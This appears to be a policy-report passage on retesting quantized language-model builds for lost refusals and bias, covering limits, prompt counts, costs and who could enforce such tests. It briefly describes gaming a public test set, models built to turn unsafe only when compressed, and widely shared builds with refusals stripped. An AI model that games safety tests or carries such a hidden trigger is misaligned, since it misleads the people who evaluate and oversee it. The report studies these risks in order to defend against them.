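Ferrara warns that testing only in English would miss most of the problem. The best evidence comes from Al Hakim and colleagues, who found a larger loss of safe answers in Korean and Arabic. Translation makes the test easier to prepare. For one set of prompts, Ferrara had one model translate 40 English items into seven other languages and a second model translate them back to catch errors. A clumsy translation matters less here than in most tests because the build and the original model both receive it.

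### Choosing the permitted loss

Researchers have used different limits. Kaya accepted a 5-point shift, and Gringras set a margin of 2 points before testing whether extra software around a model changed its safety. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar called a build dangerous only after refusals fell by 10 points. None of them based the limit on the harm the extra answers would do.

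A limit set in percentage points is also most lenient for the safest models. If a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests, a 2-point loss doubles the number it answers, from 2 in 100 to 4. If it refuses 90 percent, the same loss raises the number by a fifth, from 10 to 12. A regulator could instead limit the relative increase in answered requests to, say, 25 percent, but the test would then need far more prompts for a very safe model.

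*QuantiBias* has its own pass mark, which would not work as a legal limit because it allows no margin for error. A build passes if its rate of stereotyped answers does not rise along the range of precisions while the other scores stay flat. If three builds were equally biased, chance would put their measured rates in non-rising order only about one time in six.

The limit could depend on the model's capabilities. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a model with weak refusals may still be safe to release if it has no dangerous capabilities. By that reasoning, a small model that knows little about weapons could have a looser limit on weapons requests than a frontier model. They consider it clearly unsafe to publish the weights of a model that has dangerous capabilities, however well it refuses, because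 people can remove the refusals. A retesting rule would then matter most for builds that a company keeps on its own servers.

### How many prompts the limit requires

Suppose the rule permits a 2-point fall in the refusal rate. A build that has really lost 2 points should have at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and a build that has lost nothing should have an 80 percent chance. If each model gets its own random set of prompts, the number of prompts per model is about

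n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the refusal rate and δ is the limit, here 0.02. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent. Their sum squared is 6.18. For a model that refuses 98 percent of requests, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0004, or about 610 prompts. At 90 percent it gives about 2,780, because a rate closer to 50 percent varies more by chance.

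Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces this number. Some prompts are easier to refuse than others, and with paired prompts that variation affects both models alike. The formula becomes

n = 6.18 × d / δ²

where d is the share of prompts on which the two labels differ. If the two models' replies were unrelated, d would be 18 percent at a 90 percent refusal rate, and pairing would save nothing. In practice a build mostly refuses the same requests as its original. The labels changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in Kaya's 8-bit builds, and the table assumes values in that range.

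| Refusal rate | Limit (points) | Separate prompts, per model | Labels that differ | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 | 610 | 3% | 460 |
| 90% | 2 | 2,780 | 8% | 1,240 |
| 98% | 5 | 100 | 3% | 75 |
| 90% | 5 | 450 | 8% | 200 |

The formulas are rough for the smallest tests, in which only two or three labels would differ. They also assume that the build has lost nothing. If its true loss is 1 point, only 1 point remains before the 2-point limit, and the paired test at 90 percent needs about 4,900 prompts instead of 1,240. Many slightly worse builds would therefore fail unless their publishers ran very large tests.

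Testing in several languages makes an undamaged build more likely to fail. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of eight languages, and the results are independent, it has only a 17 percent chance of passing in all eight. Raising that to 80 percent takes about twice as many prompts per language. Pooling the results across languages would avoid this problem but could hide a serious loss in one of them. Gringras found changes between models that would similarly offset each other if pooled. When software split each task among several copies of a model, one model's score on a test of flattery fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8.

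Testing for open-ended bias takes more prompts because the rates are higher. If a quarter of answers contain a stereotype, ruling out a 5-point rise takes about 930 separate prompts per model. Ferrara estimates a similar number, several hundred to more than a thousand paired prompts per comparison. His translated set has 40 prompts per language, enough to rule out a rise of about 24 points if the analysis doesn't use pairing. Sampling several answers to each prompt helps less than adding prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

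The publisher should also have to fix the number of prompts in advance and report every attempt. A build that has lost exactly the permitted amount has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so a publisher who repeated the test ten times with new prompts would have a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. If the first result is inconclusive, the rule could allow one larger test.

### The cost for seven builds

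A publisher with seven builds has to test eight versions, because the original needs testing too. The publisher can use the original's replies in all seven comparisons.

Kadadekar's audit gives a rough basis for estimating how much processor time retesting would take. The audit used about 50 hours on a graphics processor to generate and judge 51 model versions' replies to 468 safety prompts, or about 477 replies per hour. The table applies that speed to three possible tests. The first uses 500 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The second uses 1,240 harmful prompts for a 2-point limit, 250 harmless prompts and 930 prompts for open-ended bias. The third repeats the second in eight languages.

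| Test | Prompts per version | Replies from eight versions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 5-point limit, English | 750 | 6,000 | 13 |
| Refusals with a 2-point limit, plus bias, English | 2,420 | 19,360 | 41 |
| The same in eight languages | 19,360 | 154,880 | 324 |

If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, these tests cost about $25, $80 and $650. Doubling the prompts in the last test would give an undamaged build a fair chance of passing in every language, but the test would then take about 670 hours and cost about $1,300. A model with 27 billion weights would take longer to test than Kadadekar's models, which had at most 7.6 billion, and long open-ended answers take longer than refusals. But serving software can process many prompts at once, which could cut the time considerably.

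Human labor may cost more than computing. Checking 400 of the judge's labels at one a minute takes almost seven hours, and a test in eight languages needs people who can, between them, read all eight.

### Many builds and small publishers

Even $25 is a lot for a hobbyist who makes a build with one command and gives it away. Kurt alone made thirteen builds of one model, and a popular model may have far more. If every uploader had to test, many would presumably stop publishing, and people with cheap computers would lose access to some models.

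The best reply is to limit the duty to retest to widely used builds. It could begin when a build passes a certain number of downloads or when a company serves it to paying customers. Some people would use an unsafe build before it reached the threshold, but testing would cover the builds with the most users.

A lighter test for high-precision builds would also help. In Kadadekar's audit, no GGUF build at Q5_K_M or above changed the refusal rate measured by the judge by more than 2.8 points, but he would have rejected three of the six Q2_K builds. A full exemption would be harder to justify because the audit covered only six small models. Testing only the smallest build in each range would also be risky, since Kharinaev and colleagues found that a build with fewer bits can be safer than one with more.

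Small publishers may struggle most with the requirement to run the original model, which may not fit on their machines. The developer could solve this by publishing the original's replies to a standard set of prompts. Anyone could then run only the build and compare its replies with the published ones. The compression tool could make this comparison automatically, as llama.cpp's tools already do for predictions.

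### Tests that become targets

Publishing a standard set of prompts makes the test easier to run but also easier to cheat on. A publisher could use the prompts as calibration data, or train the build to refuse those requests and little else. A build could also be fitted to the test by accident if the prompts ended up in its training data. *QuantiBias* raises this possibility for the multiple-choice bias test, on which every build did well.

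The remedy is to draw new prompts from a large private pool for each test. The build and its original would both receive the same prompts, so the comparison would remain fair even if one set were harder than another. But someone would have to keep the pool secret and run the test, which costs more than letting publishers test their own builds. As a compromise, small publishers could use the public set, with private prompts reserved for companies and the most popular builds.

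A build can also pass by refusing too much. Kadadekar classes a build as over-refusing only if its refusals rise by at least 5 points and its quality falls by at least 5. A build that refused more medical questions but otherwise wrote as well as before would not be classed this way. The rule should therefore set a separate limit on refusals of harmless requests, including those that resemble harmful ones.

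A rule of this kind is mainly useful against accidental damage. *QuantiBias* cites research showing that someone can design a model to become unsafe only when it is compressed, which is another reason to test the compressed version. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, deliberately altered open models circulate widely, with 13 million downloads by one toolmaker's own count. People who want a model without refusals can therefore get one whatever the rule requires of ordinary publishers.

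### Judges and servers

A more serious objection is that judges are unstable. In the same build's answers, Ferrara's independent judge found more than five times as many stereotypes as his routine judge. Gringras reports that a keyword-based classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Human labels are not perfectly stable either. *QuantiBias* cites a study in which removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

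Random mistakes by the judge help the publisher, even when they are equally common for both versions, because they hide part of any real loss. If the judge recognizes 90 percent of refusals and mislabels 10 percent of other replies as refusals, a true loss of 5 percentage points will appear as about 4. The publisher should therefore have people label a sample of replies from each version, and use those labels to correct the result before applying the limit. The judge should be a fixed version of an open model, so that others can repeat the test, and its input should not show which version wrote a reply. Requiring a build to pass under two unrelated judges would add protection.

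A build may also behave differently once a host runs it in other software or rounds its activations. The simplest answer is to require the host to test the service it offers, using the publisher's result as a starting point. The tester should also run the original model in the host's software to find out whether compression caused a loss, a control that Kadadekar's audit lacked. The decision about release doesn't depend on the cause, however, because the host needs to fix any version that refuses too little before offering it to users.

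### A plan approved in advance

A rule can allow repeated changes without a new review each time, as U.S. medical-device law does. Makers of some devices need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and normally need it again for certain changes. Under section 360e–4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

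The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI. It recommends that a plan describe the planned changes to the device, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. In slides on the proposed contents of a plan, the FDA adds that validation should use acceptance criteria set in advance. The agency may require the manufacturer to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

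A developer could write a similar plan for compression, listing the formats it intends to release, the safety test for each and the permitted loss. A new build that passed would need no further review, and the developer would correct any that failed. This would suit developers who release many builds, because they would settle the prompts and limits only once.

The statute also lets makers of some new devices win clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version that the agency authorized before those changes. Comparing each compressed model with the original would likewise stop losses from accumulating. Suppose someone compresses a model, fine-tunes the build and compresses it again, and refusals fall by 4 points at each of the three steps. Every version would pass a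 5-point limit if the tester compared it with the one before, but the last would be 12 points worse than the original.

The FDA can approve a plan because it already has to authorize the device, but no agency authorizes most language models. A device plan also covers changes by the manufacturer, while third parties make many of the compressed builds that people use. The FDA's approach is therefore a better precedent for a developer's own builds than for third-party builds.

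### Testing compressed driving software

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, ran something close to a safety-retention test on a different kind of model, a small neural network that steers a simulated car. They compressed the network and had each version drive five courses eight times each, under the same starting conditions as the original, for a total of 400 drives. Some courses included a crossing pedestrian or a stop sign.

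The pass criteria were set before any results were seen. On each check, such as collisions or stop violations, a version had to meet an absolute standard and be no more than a fixed amount worse than the original. It failed a course if it failed any check. The table shows some of the results. "Retrained" means that the pruned network learned to imitate the original on all five courses.

| Version | Courses passed, of five |
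|---|---|
| Original network, 8-bit | 5 |
| Pruned | 0 |
| Pruned and retrained | 5 |
| Pruned and retrained, 16-bit | 5 |
| Pruned and retrained, then rounded to 8-bit | 3 |
| Pruned and retrained, with 8-bit quantization-aware training | 3 |

Both 8-bit versions of the retrained network failed the two courses with a stop sign. The version rounded after training stopped at the line and never moved again, while the version with quantization-aware training drove through the line in 11 of 16 drives. A score based on how closely each version matched the original's steering and speed ranked the second version higher, although it was more dangerous. The same kind of score would have rejected the 8-bit version of the unpruned network, which passed every course.

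This supports testing what a compressed model does rather than how closely its outputs match the original's. It also shows why a rule might need an absolute standard as well as a relative one, since a compressed version of a bad original can pass a test that only compares the two. For language models, the absolute standard would fit better as a duty on the original developer, because someone who only compresses a model did not cause the original's weaknesses and may be unable to correct them.

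The study is small. The original network has only 73,986 weights, and Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks may behave differently and that they chose the criteria themselves. Eight drives per course are also weak evidence of safety, because a version that never fails in eight drives could still have a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent.

### A required test, disclosure or method

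The mildest rule would require publishers to state a build's measured precision, the version and software used for any safety test, and the results. Ferrara calls naming the tested configuration "a small, cheap, and specific ask". A hobbyist could comply in a minute by writing that nobody had tested the build.

Bowen and colleagues similarly argue for reporting safety results before and after developers add safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. The same applies to compression, since tests of the compressed build show how it behaves, but only a comparison with the original shows whether compression made it less safe. But their review of company reports from 2024 shows that disclosure can achieve little without a standard. They found undefined terms such as "low-refusal", missing methods, and one major model card with no safety evaluation. They therefore recommend standardized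 methods, mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies, and minimum standards for public reports.

Disclosure mainly helps people who want a safe model, such as a company choosing a build for its customers. It gives less protection to someone harmed by another person's use of the build. A required test goes further because publishers who comply can't release a build that fails. But it costs more and needs a limit that nobody has yet justified with evidence of harm. These burdens are easier to defend for a company with many users than for a hobbyist.

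The best argument for requiring alignment-aware compression is that it could help publishers who will never run a test. Ferrara argues that better compression alone will not protect fairness, because quantizers use calibration text chosen to preserve ability. *QuantiBias* derives a formula for this. Under its assumptions, the variance of the disturbance to a behaviour is at least

θ‖s‖² / C

where θ reflects how coarse the rounding is, ‖s‖ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to the weights, and C measures how well the calibration text covers the behaviour. Halving C doubles the minimum variance. On this account, adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration text might protect refusals at almost no cost.

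However, Ferrara did not measure C for refusal or bias, or test whether different calibration text would help. Methods designed to preserve safety have uneven results, and CAQ has no results for ordinary 4-bit builds, which compress only the weights. The driving study is another reason for caution, because the more elaborate quantization method produced the more dangerous driver. Toolmakers could still add a safety option, and make it the default if it works, without a law that requires today's method.

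Some methods also need more than the user's hardware can provide. Critical weight protection keeps many weights at 16 bits, which takes more memory and may be slow. In the driving study, converting the network from 32 to 16 bits halved its memory use but made it 26 percent slower, because the processor apparently couldn't calculate at 16 bits directly. With a required test, a publisher whose 4-bit build failed could choose another remedy, such as a different quantizer or a 5-bit build.

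A minimum number of bits would be simpler to require than any method. *QuantiBias* offers a formula for the minimum that a given behaviour needs:

b = ½ log₂(κz² / m²)

Here m is the margin by which the original model prefers the safe response, κ measures how strongly rounding disturbs that margin, and z depends on how often the regulator will tolerate a change. Halving the margin raises the minimum by one bit, and reducing the tolerated rate from 5 to 1 percent raises it by half a bit. Since margins differ between behaviours and models, a single minimum would be too strict for some builds and too lenient for others. The formula also assumes that rounding errors are random, but Kaya found that real errors shifted refusals in ways that random errors of the same size did not.

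The evidence therefore favours a test over a required method or a minimum number of bits. Disclosure takes little enough effort to ask of everyone who publishes a build, while the test is easiest to justify for developers, commercial hosts and the publishers of widely used builds. A 5-point limit on refusals, with a matching limit on refusals of harmless requests, would be a reasonable starting point. Publishers could at first report open-ended bias without having to meet a pass mark, because judges still disagree too much about how often it occurs for a pass mark to be comparable between tests.

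## Who could enforce a retesting rule

A required test protects people only if somebody can check the result and stop a build that fails. A cloud host can do both for the models it serves, and a large customer can insist on it. If people run the model on their own computers, the last practical place to check it is the repository that lists the file. That check doesn't cover models that people compress for private use.

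| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | Main cost | How people could avoid its check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The original and its own builds | Permission to use the model | Testing official builds, pursuing breaches | Ignoring the licence |
| Publisher of builds | The build and its settings | To release it | About 1.6 processor-hours per small build | Skipping the test or inventing a result |
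| Toolmaker | Nothing, unless the tool reports back | To finish the compression | Writing and updating the test | Switching the test off |
| Repository | Every uploaded file | To list it | Testing very many builds | Uploading elsewhere |
| Cloud host | The build, the software and the settings | To serve it | Retesting after each change | Using another host |
| Device or app maker | The build it ships, or a host's replies | To release the product | One test per release | Loading a different model |
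| Company or government buyer | Replies, and whatever the contract discloses | To buy | Staff time | Switching builds after the sale |
| Independent auditor | What the client shows it | To approve | Fees, which the client pays | Narrowing the audit |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Market access, in the EU | Expert staff | Staying outside the law's scope |

### Licences and software defaults

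A developer can use a licence to attach conditions to its weights. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta's acceptable use policy also forbids hiding a system's "known dangers" from its users. A publisher who has never tested a build's refusals knows of no danger to disclose, so this clause gives publishers an incentive not to test.

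Meta could require retesting in its licence. But many other open models, including gpt-oss, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires a notice on changed files and sets no conditions on how the changed model behaves.

The developer would also have to enforce the clause, perhaps by sending the repository a takedown notice. If someone files a valid counter-notification, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the repository's rules. Few developers would sue a hobbyist because a quantized model refuses fewer requests, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

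A toolmaker could act earlier, by making llama.cpp or LLM Compressor run a refusal test at the end of every compression. The original and the build would then be on the same machine, but that machine may not be able to run the original, because a tool can compress a model piece by piece in far less memory than the model needs to answer a prompt. These tools are open source, so a user can switch off the test, delete it from the code or keep using an older version that doesn't have it.

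If quantization software ran a safety test by default, it would still catch some accidental damage, because many people leave defaults alone. A legal duty to test would also apply to publishers who switch the test off, but a regulator can penalize only people whom it can identify and who are within its jurisdiction. The law could require publishers to post a test result, which the software would generate. Because a publisher could edit the result before posting it, someone else would need to be able to repeat the test.

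### What Hugging Face can see and refuse

Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models, according to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The site already records some of the information a retesting rule would need. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can use a field called *base_model* to name the model a build came from. The site then infers that the upload is a quantized version, or the uploader can state this directly. The page describes no field for measured precision or a safety retest.

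Many uploads lack even the link to the original. An undated count in Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer* found the link on 38 percent of about 887,000 models. Some of the rest were presumably originals with nothing to link to, and the site has more than tripled in size since then. Staff have also asked individual publishers to add the link. In *Add base_model*, an employee, julien-c, proposed it to a publisher of GGUF builds, who accepted the change.

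Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to link their quantized builds to the original and to "document performance differences". It also recommends a separate repository for each version, which gives each one its own download count. If a retesting duty began at a certain number of downloads, a publisher could stay under the threshold by uploading the same build several times under different names. A trivial edit to each copy would prevent a search for identical files from finding them.

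Hugging Face's content policy gives it enough power to enforce a retesting rule. ConductAtlas quotes provisions that let Hugging Face remove content and suspend accounts. It also quotes a clause requiring users, before they upload content, to take steps to minimize the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' label for this clause suggests it may bind only Australian users, but the clause is still a precedent for making uploaders responsible before they publish. According to ConductAtlas' automated summary, a new version of the policy binds anyone who keeps using the site for ten days after it appears, so Hugging Face could introduce a retesting duty much faster than a legislature could.

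Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* discusses milder steps than removal for models that users have flagged, such as making them less visible or restricting who can download them. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site also scans every file each time someone changes a repository, and warns users if it finds an unsafe one. A build that had lost too many refusals could carry a similar warning.

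A refusal test takes more work than a scan because the tester has to run the model. If Hugging Face held 300,000 small quantized chat models, testing them all once would cost nearly $1 million, assuming 1.6 processor-hours per model at $2 an hour. Larger models would cost more. Hugging Face could probably afford that, but starting with the most popular builds would make more sense.

Hugging Face could also verify tests that publishers pay for. According to its *Hub documentation*, a benchmark score gets a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on the company's computing service. Anyone else can submit a score, which gets a "community" badge. But EvalEval, a research coalition that collects evaluation results, notes that a model's author can reject such submissions or hide results. A publisher could therefore hide a failed safety test unless Hugging Face removed that option for safety results.

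Publishers whose builds fail could move to another site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users organized to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Those users wanted what Civitai had banned. A publisher whose build accidentally lost some refusals has less reason to move it, since a different quantizer might fix the problem.

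### NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase is not complete. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. Huang's brief departure from NVIDIA in November had raised doubts about the plan, but he returned as chief executive on 1 December.

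NVIDIA would then sell the chips, supply a quantization tool (Model Optimizer) and own the repository where many people publish their builds. It could add a refusal test to the tool, run the test on its own hardware and show the result on the model's page. No other company could connect those steps so easily. Huang writes that NVIDIA can help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, but he does not mention retesting compressed models.

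The same position would let NVIDIA favour its own products. If the test worked only with formats that Model Optimizer produces, GGUF builds and builds for Apple computers would appear as untested. In *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Axios asks whether NVIDIA will steer developers toward its product lines. Huang has promised that NVIDIA will not require its own hardware and that developers will choose their own software. NVIDIA has also published more than 500 models on the site, so it would have to enforce the safety rule on its own models.

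The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. Such questions are not evidence of wrongdoing, but a repository test would be easier to trust if an outside body chose the prompts and the permitted loss, and if publishers could run it on any hardware.

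### A 4-bit model on a cloud service

Suppose a large cloud host takes an open model's 16-bit weights directly from the developer, rounds them to 4 bits and sells access. An insurance company then uses the service in an app for its customers. The quantized model never passes through a public repository, so a check there would miss it.

The host is in the best position to test, because it has the original, the build and the serving software. If the build fails, the host can stop serving it for everyone at once. It may be reluctant to do so, because the 4-bit version is cheaper to run.

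A cloud marketplace could also check models. To list a model package on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, a seller must first validate it in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. SageMaker tests whether the package works by running a job that the seller specifies. Amazon could add a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts to that job. A seller could avoid this check by offering the model directly to customers, and the insurer's host would avoid it too if it sold access only through its own service.

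The insurer sees only the replies unless its contract entitles it to more information. The insurer could require the host to state the precision, supply a safety-retention result and give notice before changing the build. It could also send its own prompts. At $1 per million tokens, 500 replies of 500 tokens each would cost 25 cents, so staff time would be the main expense. To measure the loss from compression, the insurer would also need the original model's replies, which the developer could publish.

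Some institutions already give their staff similar advice. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* tells users to test open models for jailbreaks, unsafe output and bias, and to save the prompts and results as evidence for a risk assessment. If the university ran these tests on the exact build and software it planned to use, that would be close to a retest, but it would lack a comparison with the original model.

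Government buyers can make such evidence a condition of use. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it. If an agency cannot inspect the model, it can query the service and study the outputs. As part of this testing, an agency could ask about the model's numerical precision and reject a service whose provider would not answer. But the requirement covers only uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety, so it would probably not apply to an ordinary office chatbot. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive it.

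Whoever requires a one-time test, the host could pass it with one 4-bit build and switch to a more heavily compressed one when demand rises. The insurer could look for such a change from outside, using the equality test developed by Gao and colleagues. If the contract put the host's records within the audit's scope, an auditor could check directly which file ran on which day.

A legal duty to retest would also work best for large hosts, because they have a known address, records that a regulator can demand, and revenue to pay a fine if they lied. Current laws do not clearly require retesting, so for now the insurer's contract is the most reliable way to require it.

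### A GGUF file on a laptop

Suppose a hobbyist downloads the same weights, makes a 4-bit GGUF file with llama.cpp and uploads it to Hugging Face. A student then downloads the file and runs it on a laptop with no internet connection.

llama.cpp could offer a test when the hobbyist makes the file, but the hobbyist could decline. Hugging Face could then refuse to list the build, or mark it as untested. This is the only point at which one decision affects everyone who might download that copy. If the test finds a problem a month later, Hugging Face can remove the file from its site but not from the student's laptop.

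The program that runs the file could show a warning when the student opens it. To do so, the program would need either a test record stored in the file or a list of builds that had failed, and a laptop that stays offline would not receive updates to the list. The student could also ignore the warning or use a different program. No host, marketplace or auditor is involved, and a regulator would have no practical way to know that the student is using the model.

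If the student had made the build at home, the repository couldn't have checked it either. A rule covering this case would have to control ordinary computers or stop developers from publishing weights, which would be far out of proportion to a drop of a few points in the refusal rate. The developer could still help by publishing its own tested 4-bit build, which many people would probably download instead of making one.

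The result would be different if a company put the same GGUF file in a phone app. The model would still run offline, but the company would choose the build, know its users' likely needs and release perhaps one version a month. It could test each version before release, and an app store could ask for the test results. The check would cover everyone except users who replaced the company's model with their own.

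### Developer or modifier

People who agree on a test may still disagree about who should run it. The argument for having the developer do it is mainly efficiency. If 20 people publish nearly identical Q4_K_M builds of a popular model, requiring publishers to test would mean 20 tests, while the developer could test one build and share the result. The developer also has the original model, usually has safety tests and staff, and can foresee that people will quantize its weights.

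A model's developer does not choose the calibration text, chat template or software that another publisher uses, and two builds with the same label can behave differently. The developer also cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A developer liable for every later build might stop publishing its weights.

The person who makes the change knows the settings and can try a different method if the build fails. ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Content* reports that Hugging Face's terms already make account holders responsible for what they post. This argument is persuasive when the modifier is a cloud company, but weaker when it is an unpaid hobbyist who cannot run the original model.

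Dividing the work would avoid most of these problems. The developer would supply the original model's replies, everyone with many users would test the models they release or serve, and hobbyists would only have to disclose that they had not tested theirs.

Some cases remain hard. Suppose the original model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, a publisher's build refuses 86 percent, and a host running that build refuses 83 percent because of a faulty template. With a 5-point limit measured against the original, the publisher passes and the host fails, although the publisher caused 4 of the 7 points lost. Making the host fix the problem is still reasonable, because the host chose the build, earns money from the service and can repair the template. The developer remains responsible for the 10 percent of requests that the original did not refuse.

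### Objections from the open-source community

In July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed a letter urging the US government not to impose undue limits on open-weight models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who says he co-wrote an open letter on the subject, argues that open weights let universities, startups and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model themselves. A retesting rule would be much less restrictive than a ban on open weights, but it raises some of the same concerns.

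Quantized builds provide much of this access, and Hugging Face's own checklist recommends publishing them for users with limited computing power. Letting small publishers label a build as untested would partly answer this objection, but users would soon ignore the label if almost every build carried it.

Open-source developers can also object that the rule would give a repository too much control over what models may say. Refusals reflect the developer's choices, and a security researcher or novelist may have good reasons to want fewer of them. The test compares a build with the original model, so it does not impose a new standard. A publisher who deliberately removed refusals could declare that and skip the comparison. Some publishers would use this exception to release builds that had failed the test, but people who downloaded them would at least know that the refusals were unreliable.

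Another objection is that outsiders need open weights to find these problems. Kaya and Kadadekar could compare builds with their originals because developers had published the weights. A rule that led developers to withhold weights would reduce independent testing. This is a strong reason not to make developers liable for builds made by others. The objection is much weaker against a duty on commercial hosts, because their customers cannot inspect the model they are using.
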